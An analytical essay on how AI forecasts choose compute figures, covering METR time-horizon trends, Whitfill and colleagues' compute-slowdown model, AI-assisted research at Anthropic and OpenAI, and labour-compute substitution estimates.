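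Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its launch in October 2026, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, as EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports. Dborin's *Prediction* had forecast from the shrinking lag that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

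We would expect the lag to shrink without reaching zero if followers need the leaders' ideas and outputs, because followers can get faster at using them but can't use them before they exist. However, a lab with a tenth of the compute would also stay behind if it learned nothing from other labs. The leaders' chips would then explain the whole pattern, so the lag is weaker evidence that followers depend on the leaders than it seems.

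The two explanations imply different outcomes if the leaders were to stop for a year while followers carried on. Followers would overtake the leaders if they progress mainly through their own work. If they instead depend on the leaders, they would catch up with the last released models and then slow down, because they would have to use their smaller stock of chips to make discoveries as well as to train models.

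The lag could also grow even if followers keep copying as well as they do now. Parrack argues that the American advantage comes less from a lead of a few months than from having nine times the compute, since AI systems are starting to do AI research and more chips can run more of them. Epoch AI considers this possible within a few years. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs will gain from training directly on feedback from their users, which followers can't copy from a model's answers.

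## Which compute figures do forecasts use, and how much does the choice matter?

Four well-known forecasting models use four different compute figures. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) and the AI Futures Project's current model both use a single developer's compute, but they include different parts of it. Epoch AI's GATE (2025) uses the compute of the whole economy. Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) combines the world's compute with the share of it that goes into the largest training run.

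| Model | Compute input | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Largest training run | Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, partly by comparison with the human brain, and asked when one project could afford it. |
| Takeoff model | World compute and the largest run's share of it | The largest run can grow faster than the world's compute until its share stops rising. |
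| GATE | The whole economy's AI compute | An imaginary planner decides how much to invest in chips and divides them between training AI and running it. |
| AI Futures Project | One leading lab's compute | The project counts training, experiments and the running of AI coders separately. |

The same news can therefore change these forecasts by different amounts. If chip factories fell behind schedule, progress in GATE would slow directly. The AI Futures Project's forecast would change only if the shortage reduced the leading lab's compute. The lab might avoid that for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips, as Dean assumed for *AI 2027*.

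### From one lab's compute to the length of a task

A simpler model makes it easier to see what the choice does. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They began with two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

growth of *A* = constant × *E*^λ / *A*^β

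*Y* is the time horizon and *C* is training compute. *A* is the factor by which better methods multiply that compute, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *F* is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. *E* is experiment compute. More experiments make methods improve faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The constants λ and β set the strength of these two effects.

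If experiment compute grows steadily, the two effects come into balance. Methods that improve too quickly soon run short of easy ideas and slow down, while methods that improve too slowly speed up as experiments accumulate. Progress settles at

growth of *A* = (λ / β) × growth of *E*

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any adjustment happens within months, so they ignore the delay.

Now suppose that a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Measuring growth in logarithms,

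growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

Their last assumption is that a lab divides its research and development compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. *C* and *E* then grow at the same rate as the total, which gives

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ / β) × growth of R&D compute

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that can happen only if γ was constant too. The time horizon's growth is then proportional to the growth of compute, and halving one halves the other. If the horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows 4× a year, a fall in compute growth to 3× lengthens the doubling time to

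7 × log(4) / log(3) ≈ 8.8 months

Whitfill and colleagues use compute data only from OpenAI. They reconstructed the company's research and development spending from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, left out the cost of serving users, and converted dollars into operations. They chose OpenAI because the most data was available on both its compute and its models' time horizons. That is a sensible practical reason, but it isn't evidence about whose compute drives progress.

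The equations also leave out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues added them, using estimates for OpenAI and staff growth of 1.6× a year, and found that halving compute growth then cut the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because human staff had been growing much more slowly than compute. Leaving out researchers would matter much more if AI did the research.

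### A test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models that use the same methods but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute, both on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

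The analysis used 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest one. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

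A line that bends fits slightly better still, at 97%, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. The test also checks only part of their argument, because methods are fixed within each family. It can show the effect of extra training compute but not where better methods come from. The result is equally compatible with better methods coming from OpenAI's experiments, the whole field's experiments or a thousand university projects.

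Whitfill and colleagues subtracted the effect of training compute from the growth of the time horizon and estimated that better methods had made training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37 times.

### One-month tasks in 2029 or 2033

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030 for their forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep rising at its historical rate and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 level. OpenAI's compute then stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards.

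On the old trend, AI would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2029. The slowdown in compute growth would delay that to 2033 and delay an 80% success rate by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after compute growth slows.

The delays grow if returns to compute diminish. Under that assumption, Whitfill and colleagues forecast a seven-year delay even for one-week tasks, compared with two years in their main forecast.

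This forecast depends on OpenAI's budget, but another lab could be the first to reach one-month tasks. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's. If OpenAI slowed its spending growth in 2028 and Anthropic did not, Anthropic could reach the milestone on schedule, and the forecast would be several years too late. To predict when the milestone is first reached, a forecaster would do better to project each leading lab separately and take the earliest date.

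### If methods come from everybody's experiments

The equations don't require the training compute, *C*, and the experiment compute, *E*, to belong to the same lab. A leading lab trains models on its own chips but may get many of its methods from other companies or universities, in which case *E* is their compute.

The next table shows how this changes the doubling time, starting from seven months with methods improving 3.5× a year. It assumes each group uses a constant share of its compute for experiments. The columns differ in whose experiments produce the new methods.

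| Scenario | Leader's experiments | Whole field's experiments | Typical researchers' experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 4×, world 3×, fixed budget 1.3× | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Leader slows to 3× | 8.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| World slows to 2.6×, leader stays at 4× | 7 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Leader and world both slow to 1.7× | 18 | 16 | 10 |

Forecasts change surprisingly little when they use the whole field's experiment compute instead of the leader's. Every column includes the leader's training compute, and a slowdown in chip production slows compute growth for both the leader and the field. Using typical researchers' compute makes more difference, because it was already growing slowly. If their experiments had been producing the new methods, they could keep producing them after the labs' compute growth slowed.

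The choice of compute figure can change a forecast by almost two years. METR's longest time horizon for a public model in November 2026 was 27 hours, and a working month is about 167 hours, so one-month tasks are 2.6 doublings away. In the last row, those doublings would take about four years if methods come from the leader's experiments and a little over two if they come from typical researchers. The typical-compute column is the least plausible of the three, given how much compute recent methods have taken to find, but forecasts of a long delay depend partly on rejecting it.

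### The doubling time has halved

Since Whitfill and colleagues published their note, the time horizon has doubled much faster than every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already found a faster pace in 2024 and 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

If time-horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, and a seven-month doubling time went with compute growing 4× a year, each new doubling time would imply a particular rate of compute growth:

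compute growth = 4^(7 / doubling time in months)

| Period | Doubling time | Compute growth implied by strict proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 210 days (7 months) | 4× a year |
| 2024 | 185 days | about 5× |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | about 9× |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | about 15× |

No known lab's total compute has grown close to 15× a year. OpenAI's fleet and Anthropic's compute spending have both been growing roughly 4× a year. The forecast dates also already look late. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach a month around September 2027 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, and in mid-2028 even at the old seven-month pace.

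The proof assumed constant growth in both series. This was reasonable at the time, because METR found in 2025 that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March of that year much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But once growth in the time horizon speeds up and growth in compute does not, either each increase in effective compute now lengthens the time horizon more, or methods are improving for reasons other than experiment compute, or the measure has changed.

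Reinforcement learning is a plausible example of the first, because labs scaled it up quickly from a small base. The increase would barely show in a lab's total research and development compute, because it was small compared with the rest of the lab's work. Reinforcement learning can also explain why the acceleration had begun by 2025, before AI systems helped much with research.

### Whether the new measurements are comparable

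Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. METR needed longer tasks for the newest models, but this means that the 3.6-month and seven-month figures come from different tests.

How METR estimates human completion times has little effect on the estimated doubling time of its time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. Counting failed attempts changed the time horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which is less than about eleven days for a doubling time of 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler could not check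 whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for a typical professional, and the true time horizon has been growing faster than METR's estimate.

Equal multiples of human time also may not add equal difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

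This undermines the idea of a constant γ. A model whose time horizon lay in the flat stretch could lengthen it a lot with only a little extra ability. But the flat stretch can't explain the recent acceleration, because the best models' time horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025. If anything, it makes the acceleration more impressive, since only the older trend included this easy stretch.

The fast doubling time applies to a limited kind of work. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks are closer to the judgements a researcher makes when choosing what to work on than the coding tasks behind the trend are.

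### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Even if this acceleration is real, compute might not explain it.

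The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

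*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. METR tentatively estimated that AI help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits the earlier spread of reinforcement learning.

The reasons for the 80% figure are not public. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone. Someone looking only at those could reasonably conclude that there had been one jump,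 with Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models rule that out.

A forecaster tracking either Anthropic's training compute or the world's stock of chips, whose growth had slowed a little, would have missed this acceleration. The amount of work that Anthropic's models did for its own researchers had grown, but outsiders have no data series for that. This work does depend on compute, though, mostly the lab's own.

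### How a lab turns chips into researchers

When a lab's models write code, start experiments and check results for its own staff, the chips that run them are doing research work. The amount of such work depends on how many chips the lab sets aside for it, how much compute each AI worker needs, and how good the worker is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote this as

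research labour = human researchers + *A* × *K* / *c*

*K* is the compute a lab uses to run models, and *c* is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. *A* again stands for the quality of the lab's methods. A better method lets the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers may then find further methods.

The equation assumes that AI can replace a researcher, which real systems can't yet do, but labs already use a lot of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's September post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), put the figure at a little over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

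Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, considerably more than the $350,000 that Epoch AI gives as a junior researcher's salary at OpenAI. For an illustrative 2,000 researchers, the total would be $1.2 billion, only about 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. (It presumably costs OpenAI less than list price to run its own models, although the average researcher may use more than the median one.)

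That share could grow quickly. The median roughly quadrupled between mid-August and November's report. If it quadrupled twice more, the same 2,000 researchers would use $19 billion a year, well over a third of the 2026 budget. The lab would then have to take chips away from experiments or customers to run its AI researchers, and a single figure for its fleet would not show the important choice of how to divide those chips.

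Most academics cannot afford the same spending and usually have no cloud computing budget. They also have to wait for a lab to release its models, which the lab's own staff can use months earlier. AI help therefore makes the leading lab's compute more valuable for finding methods, even those that take only small experiments to discover, because the lab can think of and test far more of them.

It is hard to say how much extra research all this produces. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but they failed at three-quarters of the difficult coding tasks involved in serving models. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued from this figure alone that AI coders had more than doubled each researcher's total output. The argument holds only if AI-written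 code is as good and as concise as the older code, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Whitfill and colleagues left inference out of OpenAI's research and development compute because inference had mainly served customers. If a lab records its own use of AI agents as inference, the same rule would now leave out compute used for a growing part of its research.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

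Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate to the extra labour it implies. If progress in effective compute is twice as fast as before but physical compute is growing no faster, methods must be improving more than twice as fast to make up the difference. Her central guess is 2.5 to 3 times, but she uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

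Finding methods takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour when compute is unchanged. Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the current labour multiple may be around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. People tend to be poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, so the agreement between these figures is weak evidence, but both are far above the overall doubling.

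The version of Whitfill and colleagues' equation that includes researchers gives a result in the same direction. For the doubling time to fall from 7 months to 3.6 while compute grows 4× a year, research labour would have to grow about 37-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. Hiring could not produce that growth, but AI might for a while if its contribution kept growing at that rate. A fixed boost of any size would speed up progress only until ideas became harder to find.

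A shortage of compute could also limit progress, because a hundred AI researchers are little use if they all have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the results at Anthropic rule out the strictest form of this objection. Labour grew faster while compute growth did not change, and progress still roughly doubled. If compute were already a hard limit, the extra labour should have achieved very little.

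Davidson nevertheless expects that compute may become a bottleneck later. He also says that much of the progress in methods may depend on scale. If so, AI researchers without ever larger training runs would miss the most valuable methods, however quickly they worked. METR foresaw no bottleneck within the next year, which is some evidence against this.

### Why two versions of the same model disagree

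Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how well labour can replace compute in AI research. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, neither input can replace the other, and if it is above 1, they replace each other fairly easily. When a lab has ten times the labour but no extra compute, and the two inputs have equal weight, its research effort doesn't rise at all if σ is 0. It rises 3.2-fold if σ is 1, which is Cotra's assumption, and 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58.

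They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If labs buy much more compute per researcher whenever compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, the two are probably good substitutes. Their equation was

log(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × log(salary / price of compute)

The estimate of σ from 27 yearly observations was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and the labs had bought much more of it per person.

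Their other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. As final training runs grow, a lab may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments it can run:

experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute

Here *x* allows for learning from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of the final scale are just as informative, *x* is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is close enough to zero to suggest that labour can't replace experiments at all.

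The versions disagree because a unit of compute became cheaper every year, while a frontier-sized experiment needed so many more units that its total cost rose faster than salaries. Labs that could replace experiments with researchers should have responded by running fewer experiments per staff member, but in the data that number did not fall.

However, the way the data were constructed made this result almost inevitable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every lab the same number of frontier-sized experiments in every year (apart from *x*), and a quantity that never changes will naturally look essential to labs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

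The estimate of 2.58 depends on the same assumption, though less directly. It also treats a given amount of compute as equally useful for research regardless of the size of frontier models, which seems unlikely when some methods look good only at small scale. The true value is probably between the two estimates, but that range is consistent both with AI researchers needing few extra chips and with their being nearly useless without extra chips.

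The two versions also imply different ways to count compute. If raw compute matters, a lab that quadruples its chips can do four times as much testing. But if the number of near-frontier experiments matters, a lab that quadruples both its research compute and its largest run can do no more of them than before, because each one now takes four times as much compute.

### Matching the figure to the question

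No single compute series suits every forecast, because the compute used to make a capability possible often differs from the compute used to spread it or to develop the next method.

| Forecasting question | Compute figure to use | What else the forecast needs |
|---|---|---|
| When will a capability first appear? | R&D compute at each of the few best-resourced labs, with final training, experiments and AI researchers counted separately | Progress in methods, and the chance that a lab other than the largest gets there first |
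| When will it be widely available? | Training compute at the labs that follow, and the compute users need to run the model | The date of first arrival, how fast the compute requirement falls, and how much followers can learn by distillation |
| How quickly will researchers find new methods? | Experiment compute across the field, counting only groups that can run a large enough test | The size of test that a useful result requires, and how much research AI can do |
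| What would a compute slowdown do? | The leading labs' R&D compute and the world total, as separate series | Whether the leaders' share can still rise, and whether AI labour can replace experiments |
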